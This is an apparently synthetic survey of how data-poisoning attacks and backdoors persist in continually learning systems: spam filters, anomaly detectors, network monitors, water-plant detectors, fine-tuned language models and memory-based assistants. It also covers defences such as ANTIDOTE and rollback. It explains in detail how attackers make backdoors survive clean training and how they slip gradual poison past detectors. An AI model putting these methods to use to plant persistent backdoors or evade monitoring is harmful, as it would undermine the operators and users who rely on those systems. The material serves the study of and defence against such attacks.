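# How poisoning attacks persist in models that keep learning, and how they are removed

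## Why continued learning both admits and removes an attack

A spam filter learns from labelled examples. It counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and scores new messages by those counts. Because both kinds of mail change over time, an organisation may retrain its filter every week on the mail its staff have received. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore add to the filter's training data.

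In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a filter of this kind: SpamBayes, a program with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attack messages were long lists of ordinary words. The messages really were spam, so the training process labelled them correctly, and the damage came from the labels. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score of

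$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h_w$ the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose "invoice" appears in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and in 100 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, fairly good evidence that a message is legitimate. Add 101 attack messages that all contain "invoice" and the score rises to 0.52, which is hardly evidence of anything. Every other word on the list shifts in the same way.

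With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misfiled so much legitimate mail that Nelson and colleagues judged most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. The attack was larger than its 1% share of the messages suggests, because the attack messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as the entire original training set.

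Poisoning changes a model's behaviour by inserting or altering data or updates that it learns from. The word-list attack makes the spam filter unreliable for everyone. Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower version, in which a company sends a customer spam full of a rival's name and products so that the filter learns to block the rival's bid. A well-informed attacker could keep the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time. This attack is close to what later researchers call a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, while the model works normally on everything else. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

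Now suppose the attacker stops, and next week's mail contains nothing from them. Retraining on that mail is a clean update. The attack's persistence is how much of it remains after one clean update, or after fifty. Persistence depends heavily on what the organisation retrains on and what it carries over from the old model.

### Where the poison sits

The organisation might keep every message it has ever received and rebuild the filter from the whole archive. Each rebuild then learns from the 101 attack messages again, and clean mail only dilutes their effect. Once the clean part of the archive has grown tenfold in the same proportions, the score of "invoice" is back down to 0.17, still nearly double its original value. To remove the rest of the effect, someone has to find the attack messages, delete them and retrain the filter. Keeping the archive makes it possible to remove the effect completely,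 because the filter can be rebuilt from everything except those messages.

Keeping all the training data is often impractical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict machine maintenance at the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Rebuilding the model from a window of recent data takes less storage and computation. Poison enters with the newest batch and leaves by eviction, when the window moves past it. For example, a mail filter rebuilt each week from the last eight weeks of mail is free of an attack at the eighth clean update, even if nobody noticed the attack.

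Large neural networks are too expensive to rebuild every week, so their operators usually fine-tune them, that is, continue training the existing weights (the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next) on new data. Doing this over a sequence of tasks or batches, usually without keeping all the earlier data, is called continual learning. Online learning is the extreme case, with an update after every item or small batch. In a model updated this way, the effect of poisoned data stays in the weights, so deleting the attacker's emails from the archive does nothing to a network that has already trained on them. Later training can remove the attack by overwriting the weights that carry it. The operator can also remove it deliberately by going back to an earlier copy of the weights, by unlearning (altering the model to cancel the influence of chosen data) or by pruning (cutting out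 suspect units).

Some systems learn without changing their weights. An assistant built on a language model can save notes about past conversations in a separate store and look them up later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that chatbots that seem to remember their users work this way. An attacker can poison such an assistant by getting it to note that a certain sender is trustworthy. The note stays until somebody deletes it or the store drops it to make room, and fine-tuning the model on clean data doesn't remove it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. The harmful document can still be hard to find among millions, and attacks on the memory of AI agents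 exploit that.

Some systems deployed in 2026 update their weights during use, while others keep them fixed between versions. Recommendation systems commonly learn from live use, and *Inherit4Rec* (2026) describes industrial recommenders as training incrementally on streams of clicks, views and conversions. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has an advertising model that serves over 400 million users. In *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), its engineers describe an online learner that sends new weights to the serving machines in real time. The company's live-stream advertising model, described in *TAGR* (2026), also trains continually but sends its new weights at intervals. Among coding assistants, Cursor's Composer learns from its users' reactions. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor can release a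 new version every five hours, after testing it. The big chatbots mostly change only when a new version comes out. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given model name never change, though the software around them can. Users' text can still be used to train later versions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business and API data by default. Poison in a conversation could therefore reach the weights only in a later version.

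### When a clean update overwrites an attack

Overwriting is the least predictable of these ways an attack can disappear, because nobody directs it at the attack. It is a by-product of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still affects large language models, because new learning adjusts the same weights that held the old. A network can forget a backdoor this way, but it may also lose its safety training, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out is stored in those weights too.

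Whether a particular clean update weakens a particular attack is, to a first approximation, a matter of geometry. Let $L_a$ be the attack's loss, a number that is low when the model does what the attacker wants on inputs with the trigger. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of that loss, the direction in which a change of the weights raises it fastest, and let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean data. A clean training step of size $h$ moves the weights by $-h\,g_c$, and so it changes the attack's loss by about

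$$\Delta L_a \approx -h\,(g_a\cdot g_c) = -h\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Take $h = 0.01$ and gradients of length 2 and 1. If the cosine is −0.2, the two objectives pull somewhat against each other, and the clean step raises the attack's loss by 0.004. If the cosine is +0.6, the clean step lowers the attack's loss by 0.012. In that case the defender's own training has strengthened the backdoor.

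This holds only for small steps. The formula treats the loss as linear, and the error from ignoring curvature grows with the square of the step size. If the curvature is at most 100, a step of 0.01 along a clean gradient of length 1 can add up to 0.005 to the attack's loss beyond what the formula predicts. At a cosine of +0.2, the formula predicts that the attack's loss will fall by 0.004, but curvature can turn that into a rise of 0.001. At +0.6, the attack's loss still falls even with the largest curvature error.

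An experiment on language models fits this picture. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted two backdoors in a model that labels the sentiment of sentences, then fine-tuned it on clean examples of the same task. An ordinary backdoor, whose gradient had a cosine of 0.20 with the clean task's gradient, fell from 100% success to 70%. A backdoor built to raise the cosine reached 0.60 and stayed at 100% success. Cui and colleagues say the ordinary backdoor conflicted with the clean task, but its cosine was positive, so by the first-order rule alone the clean training should have strengthened it. Their bound on the attack's loss also contains a remainder that grows with the square of the update, which may explain the 30-point drop. It may also matter that they measured the gradients at the model's last layer of token representations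 instead of across all its weights, and that gradients change direction during training. With two data points, it is hard to conclude more than that a small positive cosine did not protect the attack.

Gradient length also matters. A model that already fits the clean data well has a short clean gradient, so more training on similar data barely changes the weights or the backdoor. Data that have drifted produce longer gradients. This may partly explain why earlier researchers found that fine-tuning removed backdoors poorly from models that otherwise stay fixed, while Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, saw backdoors fade from image classifiers that they kept fine-tuning on shifting data. Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean fine-tuning brings a poisoned model arbitrarily close to the model that clean data alone would have produced,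 and that heavier poisoning makes this take longer. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. Deep networks don't have such a loss, and they can settle at weights that handle clean data perfectly but keep the backdoor.

Whether clean training data overwrites a backdoor depends on which examples it contains. *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) examines this in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. For example, a backdoor might make the model label green cars as dogs. Pictures of other cars look much like the poisoned pictures but carry the correct label, so training on them weakens the backdoor. Pictures of dogs carry the attacker's label and help to preserve it. When Dai and Li removed the first kind of picture from the honest participants' data, the backdoor lasted much longer. It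 faded sooner when they removed the second kind, and removing anything else made little difference. A clean update that contains no cars can therefore leave the backdoor intact.

### How an attacker stays

The most direct way to make a poisoning attack last is to keep sending poison. This works against every way the model loses poison, since each batch replaces what eviction or overwriting has removed. Li and colleagues found that repeated poisoning did prolong their backdoors. But the attacker needs continued access and stays exposed to detection. Dai and Li describe this problem in earlier attacks on federated learning, where the backdoors vanished soon after the attackers left, and staying made the attackers easier to catch.

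An attacker with only one chance can try to plant something that later training does not disturb. Cui and colleagues aimed for a positive cosine by aligning the attack with the clean task, but an attacker can also aim for a product near zero. *ATAAT* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, describes a backdoor confined to weights that the model otherwise hardly uses. Clean gradients barely change those weights, so clean training overwrites little of the backdoor. This argument assumes that later tasks also leave those weights idle, which might not hold if the task changes enough. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) attributes the persistence of a backdoor in the same class of robot models partly to the opposite arrangement, in which the attack shares its weights with normal skills and a defender has no separate part to cut out. Both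 explanations can be right, since the first concerns accidental overwriting and the second concerns deliberate removal.

Dai and Li hold that forgetting will eventually erase any backdoor, however strong the attacker. The first-order rule does not guarantee this. If the clean gradient never opposes the attack, only large steps or changes in the data can erase the backdoor, and neither is certain to happen.

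Finally, the attacker can get the system itself to store or reproduce the poison. An archive that keeps everything stores it automatically. Replay, the standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting, can also preserve it, because the operator mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into each new round of training. If a poisoned example gets into the store, every later round teaches the backdoor again, long after the attacker has gone. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that small devices are especially exposed, because a few poisoned examples make up a large share of a small store. Replay can help an attacker even when the store is clean. Cui and colleagues found that methods against forgetting made their aligned backdoor last longer, provided the model still performed well on the task they had tied it to. A model can also reproduce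 poison in its own output, which then enters the training data of a later version.

### Measuring persistence

One common measure counts the updates for which attack success stays above a threshold. Li and colleagues call this survivability and set the threshold at 50%. Dai and Li use a similar measure, lifespan, which is the number of rounds from the end of poisoning to the last round in which success is above the threshold. The two measures can differ. If success after each of five clean updates is 90%, 70%, 45%, 60% and 30%, survivability is 2, because success fell below 50% at the third update, and lifespan is 4, because success was above 50% again at the fourth. Both measures are hard to compare between experiments, because an update may be a single averaging of participants' models or a whole round of fine-tuning on new data. The score also can't exceed the number of updates an experiment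 tracks. Li and colleagues followed each backdoor for 14 updates, so a backdoor that would have lasted for 14 and one that would have lasted for 1,000 get the same score.

The other common measure is the ratio of final to initial success. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* the backdoor worked in 86.4% of trials at first and in 73.4% after 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, a ratio of 85%. The initial rate should be reported with the ratio, since a weak backdoor that drops from 20% to 18% scores 90%. The ratio also doesn't separate forgetting the attack from getting worse at everything. The robot's success on ordinary tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2% over the same 5,000 steps, so some of the failed attacks were probably just failed movements. *BadGCL* (2026), which studies models that learn from a succession of graphs (networks of linked items), addresses this by limiting both kinds of decline.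 After the attacker has left and the model has gone through its later clean tasks, attack success and performance on clean inputs may each drop by no more than a stated amount.

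## Gradual poisoning of filters that retrain on recent data, since 2006

In the early 2000s, researchers who trained systems to detect viruses and network intrusions usually assumed that nobody would tamper with the training data. Blaine Nelson, then a student at Berkeley, worked on a system that learned what normal outgoing email looked like and quarantined computers that seemed to be spreading a virus. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalls that the team never considered malicious training data and that this oversight led to a first study of the problem.

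In a 2006 paper, Nelson and Anthony Joseph calculated how much data an attacker must send before a simple detector accepts a chosen malicious item. Reassuringly, the amount grows exponentially with the distance the detector has to shift. But their detector kept every item it had accepted, so it also adapted more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) repeated the calculation for a detector that learns from a fixed number of items, and found that the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the shift.

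### Dragging the centre

Both calculations concern an anomaly detector, which learns from normal data and flags anything too far from it. The detector turns each item, such as a web request, into a list of numbers that gives its position as a point in space. It averages its $n$ stored points to find their centre, the centroid. It accepts new points within a fixed distance $r$ (the acceptance radius) of the centroid and flags the rest. Only accepted points join the training data.

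The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point outside this ball. They can't alter the stored data, but they can send new points, and Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows exactly where the centroid is. This is pessimistic but plausible, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can train much the same detector. The attacker's best move is to send a point on the line from the centroid to the target, right at the edge of the ball. The detector would flag a point further out, and a point off the line would move the centroid partly in another direction. The centroid moves slightly towards the target, the ball moves with it, and the attacker places the next point at the new edge.

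Let $D$ be the shift of the centroid, measured in radii. If the detector keeps everything, the first attack point is one of $n+1$ and moves the centroid by $1/(n+1)$ radii. The next moves it by $1/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ attack points the shift is

$$D_i=\frac{1}{n+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

so a shift of $D$ radii takes at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ attack points. Retraining in batches raises the price further, because the ball stays still while a batch arrives and no batch can move the centroid by a full radius. Nelson gives the minimum for $T$ retrainings as $n\left[(1-D/T)^{-T}-1\right]$. With 1,000 clean points at the start, a shift of 2 radii would take 15,000 attack points over four retrainings, and no number of points would achieve it in two.

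A detector with a fixed window of $n$ points has to drop one for each point it accepts. Kloft and Laskov compare four rules for choosing which one goes: the oldest point, a random point, the stored point nearest to the new one, or the average of all the stored points. Dropping the average simply means moving the centroid $1/n$ of the way towards each new point, so the detector needn't store individual points at all. Every attack point then moves the centroid by $1/n$ radii, and

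$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average as dropping the average, because a random stored point lies, on average, at the centroid. Dropping the oldest point is somewhat worse for the defender, because the oldest points are clean and lie furthest from where the attacker is heading, although Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent too. In a step-by-step calculation with $n=1{,}000$, a shift of 2 radii takes about 1,160 attack points when the detector drops the oldest point, compared with 2,000 when it drops the average.

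The table below puts $n=1{,}000$ into the two formulas. These figures are arithmetic for illustration, and nobody measured them in an experiment.

| Shift of the centroid | Attack points needed, window of 1,000 (average dropped) | Attack points needed, everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 4 radii | 4,000 | 53,598 |

Keeping all past data protects well against large shifts but hardly at all against small ones, and real attacks may need only a small shift. Kloft and Laskov compared ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute with 20 kinds of web attack from a standard security-testing toolkit. The typical attack of each kind lay at most 0.18 radii outside the ball. At that distance, the attacker needs 17 extra points if the filter has unlimited memory.

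### Why dropping the nearest point doesn't help

Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one looks like a good defence. If attack points arrive close together, each replaces the one before it, so the clean points stay and the centroid barely moves.

An attacker can get around this by choosing which stored point to replace. Each stored point is surrounded by a region of space that is closer to it than to any other stored point. The attacker finds the region that extends furthest in the direction they want the centroid to move, and puts the new point in its far corner. The new point replaces the stored one, and the centroid moves by $1/n$ of the distance between them.

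How far the attacker gets therefore depends on how large these regions are, and in high dimensions they are very large. Kloft and Laskov make a rough estimate by treating the regions as $n$ small balls of radius $\rho$ that together fill the acceptance ball. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so $n\rho^{d}=r^{d}$, and

$$\rho=r\,n^{-1/d}$$

For 100 stored points, $\rho$ is a tenth of the acceptance radius in two dimensions. In 100 dimensions, $\rho$ is about 95% of the radius, so a single replacement can move a point almost a full radius.

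Simulations with 100 stored points agreed with this. The shift grew linearly with the number of attack points whatever the dimension, and faster in higher dimensions. In the highest dimensions, dropping the nearest point was even less secure than dropping the average. Web traffic falls at the high-dimensional, less secure end of this range. Kloft and Laskov needed about 250 dimensions to capture 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. When they attacked a detector that stored 250 requests and dropped the nearest one, the shift grew about half as fast as the $i/n$ formula predicts. Even so, each attack got through with at most 35% as many points as the detector stored.

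### An attacker who sends only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has sent every point that arrives. On a busy website they would compete with honest visitors, whose requests pull the centroid back. Suppose a fraction $v$ of arriving points comes from the attacker and the detector drops the average. An attack point moves the centroid forward by $1/n$ radii. A clean point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centroid back by $D/n$. The expected change per arrival is

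$$\frac{v-(1-v)D}{n}$$

This is positive while the shift is small and falls to zero at

$$D=\frac{v}{1-v}$$

However long the attack runs, the centroid's shift, measured in radii, levels off at the number of attack points per clean point. At $v=0.05$ the attacker sends one point for every 19 clean ones, so the centroid settles about 0.053 radii from where it began.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the window size, so a longer window only slows the attacker down. With $n=1{,}000$ and $v=0.05$, the centroid covers half the distance to the ceiling in about 730 arrivals and 99% of it in about 4,850. After that, the attacker's points only hold the centroid in place. The ceiling applies to the average shift, so with a small window the centroid can move somewhat past it by chance. Kloft and Laskov show that this random variation vanishes as the window grows and the campaign lengthens.

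Solving the formula for $v$ gives the share of traffic an attack needs, $v=D/(1+D)$. For the 20 kinds of web attack, this share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation, an attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2% failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. To supply 15% of the requests to a site with a million honest requests a day, an attacker would have to send about 176,000 a day. That much traffic is expensive to send and easy to notice, but a site with 1,000 honest requests a day would take only 176.

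### How clean data undo a shift, and when they can't

If the attacker stops and the detector still accepts clean points, the centroid drifts back. When the detector drops the average, each clean point multiplies the shift by $1-1/n$. With $n=1{,}000$, about 693 clean points halve it. If the detector drops the oldest point instead, the attack is completely gone after 1,000 clean points.

Keeping every point makes a detector harder to poison, but also makes it recover much more slowly. Halving a shift takes as many new clean points as the detector already stores. After the 2-radius attack in the table, it holds 7,389 points, 1,000 of them clean and 6,389 from the attacker, so it needs another 7,389 clean points to reduce the shift to 1 radius.

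All these recovery times assume that the detector keeps accepting clean points, which is no longer true after a large shift. In Kloft and Laskov's model, all clean data starts inside the ball, within 1 radius of the original centre. After the centre shifts by 2 radii, the new ball touches the old one at a single point. The detector then flags practically all clean data and doesn't train on what it flags, so clean traffic can no longer pull the centre back and the shift lasts until somebody intervenes.

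In high dimensions this can happen much earlier, because most clean points lie almost at right angles to the direction of the attack, as seen from the original centre. If a clean point is 0.9 radii from that centre, its distance from the centroid after a shift of $D$ is about $\sqrt{0.81+D^{2}}$, which exceeds 1 once $D$ passes 0.44. If typical clean points lie that far out, a shift of less than half a radius would exclude them.

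Lock-in also removes the limit on how far an attacker with a small share of the traffic can shift the detector. Once the detector rejects most clean points, an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic may supply nearly all the points it learns from. The shift can then grow by almost $1/n$ radii with each attack point, as if the attacker controlled all the data.

An attacker can hardly do this quietly, because a detector that flags most honest traffic produces a flood of false alarms. Kloft and Laskov turn this into a defence. The operator sets a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate, the share of clean points that the detector flags. If the rate goes over the limit, the operator loads a safe earlier state of the detector and temporarily stops it learning, an automatic form of the rollback that a later section covers. With this rule the average shift can't exceed

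$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

For $v=0.05$ and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, slightly above the 0.053 that holds if the detector never rejects a clean point. In their web-traffic tests, the normal false-alarm rate was 0.1%, and they judged 0.5% a reasonable limit.

The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to measure. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the operator knows which points are clean. A genuine change in traffic would also raise the false-alarm rate and trigger the reset, and the safe state would then be out of date.

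### A network monitor that retrained every week

Researchers at Berkeley and Intel attacked a more complicated detector, which other researchers had proposed for spotting floods of traffic in backbone networks. The detector measures the traffic on every link every five minutes, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the measurements vary most. In Abilene, an American research network, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treats traffic along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them. It retrains every week because traffic patterns change.

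An attacker planning a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a target with traffic, can try to hide it from this detector by sending varying amounts of junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route during the week before. The added variation shifts PCA's normal directions towards that route. Less of the attack traffic then falls outside those directions, so the detector may not raise an alarm.

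Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested poisoning on recorded traffic from the Abilene network. The detector missed 4% of simulated floods when trained on clean data. One week of chaff (junk traffic added by the attacker) doubled that rate when it raised average traffic on the affected links by 4%, and brought it to 24% when it raised traffic by 10%. Nelson's later account gives 28% for the 10% increase. This attacker could see only the traffic on the link where they added chaff. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%.

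A 10% jump in one week might attract attention, so the researchers also tried increasing the chaff over several weeks. They called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the story that a frog won't notice water heating slowly. Nelson reports that after three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods when traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, and more than 70% when it grew by 15% a week. At 2% a week, the detector missed more than half after ten weeks.

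The poisoning carries over from one week to the next through the way the detector filters its training data. The detector trains only on the previous week's measurements, so all older chaff is gone. But before each retraining it discards the measurements it flags as abnormal, and a slightly poisoned detector flags less of the next batch of chaff. At the three slower growth rates, it discarded only about 5% of the chaff. At 15% a week, it discarded much more at first, but after a month of poisoning its rejection rate had dropped to about the same level. The attacker therefore has to keep adding chaff. If the chaff stopped and the detector still accepted normal traffic, retraining on one clean week should be enough to remove the poison's effect.

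*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the boiling frog attack as a way to use significantly less chaff by running a moderately longer campaign. A one-week attack needs to increase traffic by about 18% to hide half of the floods. Three weeks of 5% weekly growth, if it compounds, leave the links carrying about 16% more traffic than at the start. Measured at the peak, the reduction is small, and the attacker's main gain is that no single week shows a large jump.

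The multi-week results also come from simulated traffic. Nelson had six months of real measurements, but the traffic changed so much that the detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without poisoning. The simulated traffic had stable patterns, which are ideal for PCA, and Nelson argues that a detector vulnerable under those conditions would probably be vulnerable in practice too. That seems fair, but because the detector already had trouble with real traffic, the simulated evasion rates are weak evidence of how many weeks a poisoning campaign would take on a real network.

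### ANTIDOTE

PCA is easy to distort because it finds directions of high variance, and variance squares each measurement's distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2. Changing the 12 to 100 raises the variance to about 1,311, but the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, stays at 1.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) built a defence on this idea. Its detector, ANTIDOTE, uses a version of PCA that looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, and sets its alarm threshold with statistics that extreme values barely affect.

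In Nelson's tests, ANTIDOTE worked almost as well as ordinary PCA on clean data and missed roughly half as many floods after a week of poisoning. It did better still against gradual attacks, missing fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks when chaff grew by 1% or 2% a week. At 5% and 15% a week, the attacker's success peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because ANTIDOTE discarded more of the chaff as it grew. Ordinary PCA, by contrast, became less able to reject chaff as the attack went on.

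How ANTIDOTE would fare against an attacker who knew about it is less clear. The all-seeing attacker did best against ordinary PCA and worst against ANTIDOTE, but Nelson had optimised that attack for ordinary PCA. Chaff added at random times, without any knowledge of the network, worked better against ANTIDOTE. It shifted about half of the measurements by the same amount, and even a median helps little when half of the data have moved. Nelson left the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question.

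### Screening a spam filter's training mail

Nelson's dissertation also describes a defence for SpamBayes, the filter that word-list emails had made useless. The defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, leaves a message out of the training data if learning from it makes the filter noticeably less accurate. In Nelson's tests on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, 1% of them from an attacker, it caught every word-list attack but also threw out about 3% of the training messages that were not attacks.

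The narrower attack on one particular email mostly still worked. It leaves accuracy on other mail almost unchanged, so it is hard to detect by testing overall accuracy. Gradual poisoning should be similarly hard to detect, since each item is meant to have very little effect by itself.

People may have sent this kind of message to real filters. Nelson reproduces four real emails that look like the attacks in the experiments. None of them advertises anything. Three contain many different rare words, as a word-list attack would. The fourth repeats its words more, perhaps to get past a rule in another filter, SpamAssassin, that catches messages with too many different words. The senders could have been trying to poison a filter or testing which messages got through.

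### Neural networks in water plants

By 2020 researchers had proposed neural networks for detecting attacks on factories and water plants, and some expected them to be harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested autoencoders, networks that compress a stretch of sensor readings into fewer numbers and try to reconstruct the readings from them. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The operator regularly retrains the autoencoder on recent readings that raised no alarm.

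The attacker in this study controls a sensor. They might want it to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. To prepare, they feed the detector false readings that move in small steps from the normal signal towards the one they plan to send. This works like the centroid attack, except that it shifts a network's weights instead of a centroid.

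Kravchik and Shabtai took recordings from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research, and tried to hide ten attacks on the plant by poisoning a detector. They couldn't hide any of the ten at full strength. They could hide weakened versions of four, but three of those were detected again when they added two related sensors to the detector's inputs. The fourth was too weak to raise an alarm even without poisoning, and they couldn't hide it after they lowered the alarm threshold. Tests on artificial signals also showed that larger training sets took more poison. They concluded that such detectors resist poisoning, perhaps because physical laws tie the readings of different sensors together.

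A follow-up, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), largely reversed that conclusion. It tested whether poisoning could hide seven of the ten attacks. Moving in small steps towards the target hid all seven when the network reconstructed two readings at a time. With 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, the same method hid six, using between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences for each. The exception was an attack that lowered the reported water level by a millimetre every second. A more elaborate method, which calculates how each poisoned sequence will change the trained network, hid between four and six of the seven.

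The two studies used the same basic kind of network but scaled the readings differently and chose different combinations of sensors, so it is hard to say what changed the outcome. It may have mattered that the later network's outputs could cover twice the range of its normal training data, which left room for poison as well as legitimate drift. Still, the earlier result depended on how the researchers had set up the detector, and an operator can't assume that a neural network will resist gradual poisoning just because it models a physical process.

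These experiments still gave the attacker considerable advantages. Kravchik and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the detector, and the water-plant tests replayed recorded data. In a running plant, the control system reacts to false readings, for example by opening a valve, and this can expose or weaken the poison. They found the small-step attack harder to carry out on a simulated chemical plant that did react. They also point out that in a very slow campaign, normal changes in the plant can make the earlier poison ineffective before the attacker is ready to use it.

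## Planning an attack on a data stream, 2018 to 2026

Until 2018, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker sees the whole training set, alters part of it once and waits for the victim to train on it. The attacks on retraining filters took place over time, but most followed a simple rule, such as always placing the next point at the edge of the acceptance ball. From 2018, several groups modelled the attacker as a planner who chooses each poisoned item for its effect on everything the model learns afterwards.

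### Where in the stream to put the poison

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) begins with an attacker who knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, and can alter a limited number of items. The attack targets a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two classes from the sign of the total. After each item, the classifier adjusts its weights slightly to reduce its loss on that item.

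The best plan depends on when the attacker needs the model to be wrong. In the semi-online setting, the attacker only cares about the final classifier, as when a company trains a model on a stream and then deploys it. In the fully-online setting, the classifier is used while it learns, like a tool that predicts share prices and keeps training on them, so the attacker tries to maximise the total error across all versions of the classifier.

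Altering one item changes every later version of the weights. Wang and Chaudhuri calculate this effect by working backwards through the updates, and use it in three strategies. The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever item currently has the most influence on the attacker's objective. The Interval attack looks for the best run of consecutive items to alter. The Teach-and-Reinforce attack alters items at the start to move the classifier towards the attacker's objective, then alters more at regular intervals to stop clean data from reversing the change.

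The tests used streams of 400 items from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam. The Incremental and Interval attacks damaged the final classifier most, while Teach-and-Reinforce did the most damage over the whole stream. The best of the three always did more damage than an attack that did not use the order of the data.

The best place in the stream for poison depended on the size of the classifier's steps. When the steps stayed the same size or shrank slowly, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream, where few clean items follow to overwrite the poison. When the steps shrank quickly, in proportion to $1/t$, the attacks concentrated on the start. The 400th step is then 1/400 as large as the first, so late clean items can overwrite very little, as with a detector that keeps every point. Classifiers with quickly shrinking steps were also the most vulnerable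 overall.

### What it costs not to know the future

A real attacker can't see the rest of the stream. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, took this advantage away and described the attack as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The state at time $t$ consists of the model's weights $\theta_t$ and the clean item $z_t$ that has just arrived. The attacker's action is the item $a_t$ that they pass on in its place, and the model updates on $a_t$. Each step costs the attacker

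$$g_t=\lambda\,N(\theta_t)+P(z_t,a_t)$$

where $N$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $P$ measures how much they altered the item, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For a backdoor, $N$ could be the model's loss on inputs with the trigger. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total of $\gamma^t g_t$ over all future steps, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

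The attacker uses the items seen so far to estimate what will arrive next. They plan many steps ahead on simulated data, carry out only the first step, and plan again when the next item arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried a planner that learns a policy by reinforcement learning before the attack starts and then applies it without further planning.

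In the simplest experiment, the data came from two clusters centred on −1 and +1. The victim estimated the two centres, starting from −2 and +2, so clean data would pull its estimates inwards. The attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. Over 500 items, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attack that minimised only the immediate cost. The two planners had total costs of 1,265 and 1,267, less than 1% above the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew every future item.

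The planners altered the early items heavily and then needed only small changes to hold the centres in place. In several tests on real data, their cumulative results were therefore worse than with no attack for about the first 50 items, and better after that. The greedy attacker did not make these large early changes, and did little better than no attack in any of the ten real-data tests. Planning 80 steps ahead matched the all-knowing attacker in all seven tests where that much computation was feasible. In the other three, the planners looked only 20 steps ahead and did worse than the all-knowing attacker.

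Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the cost of ignorance. If the attacker's estimate of the data distribution is off by $\varepsilon$ (the absolute differences in probability, added up), the extra cost is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

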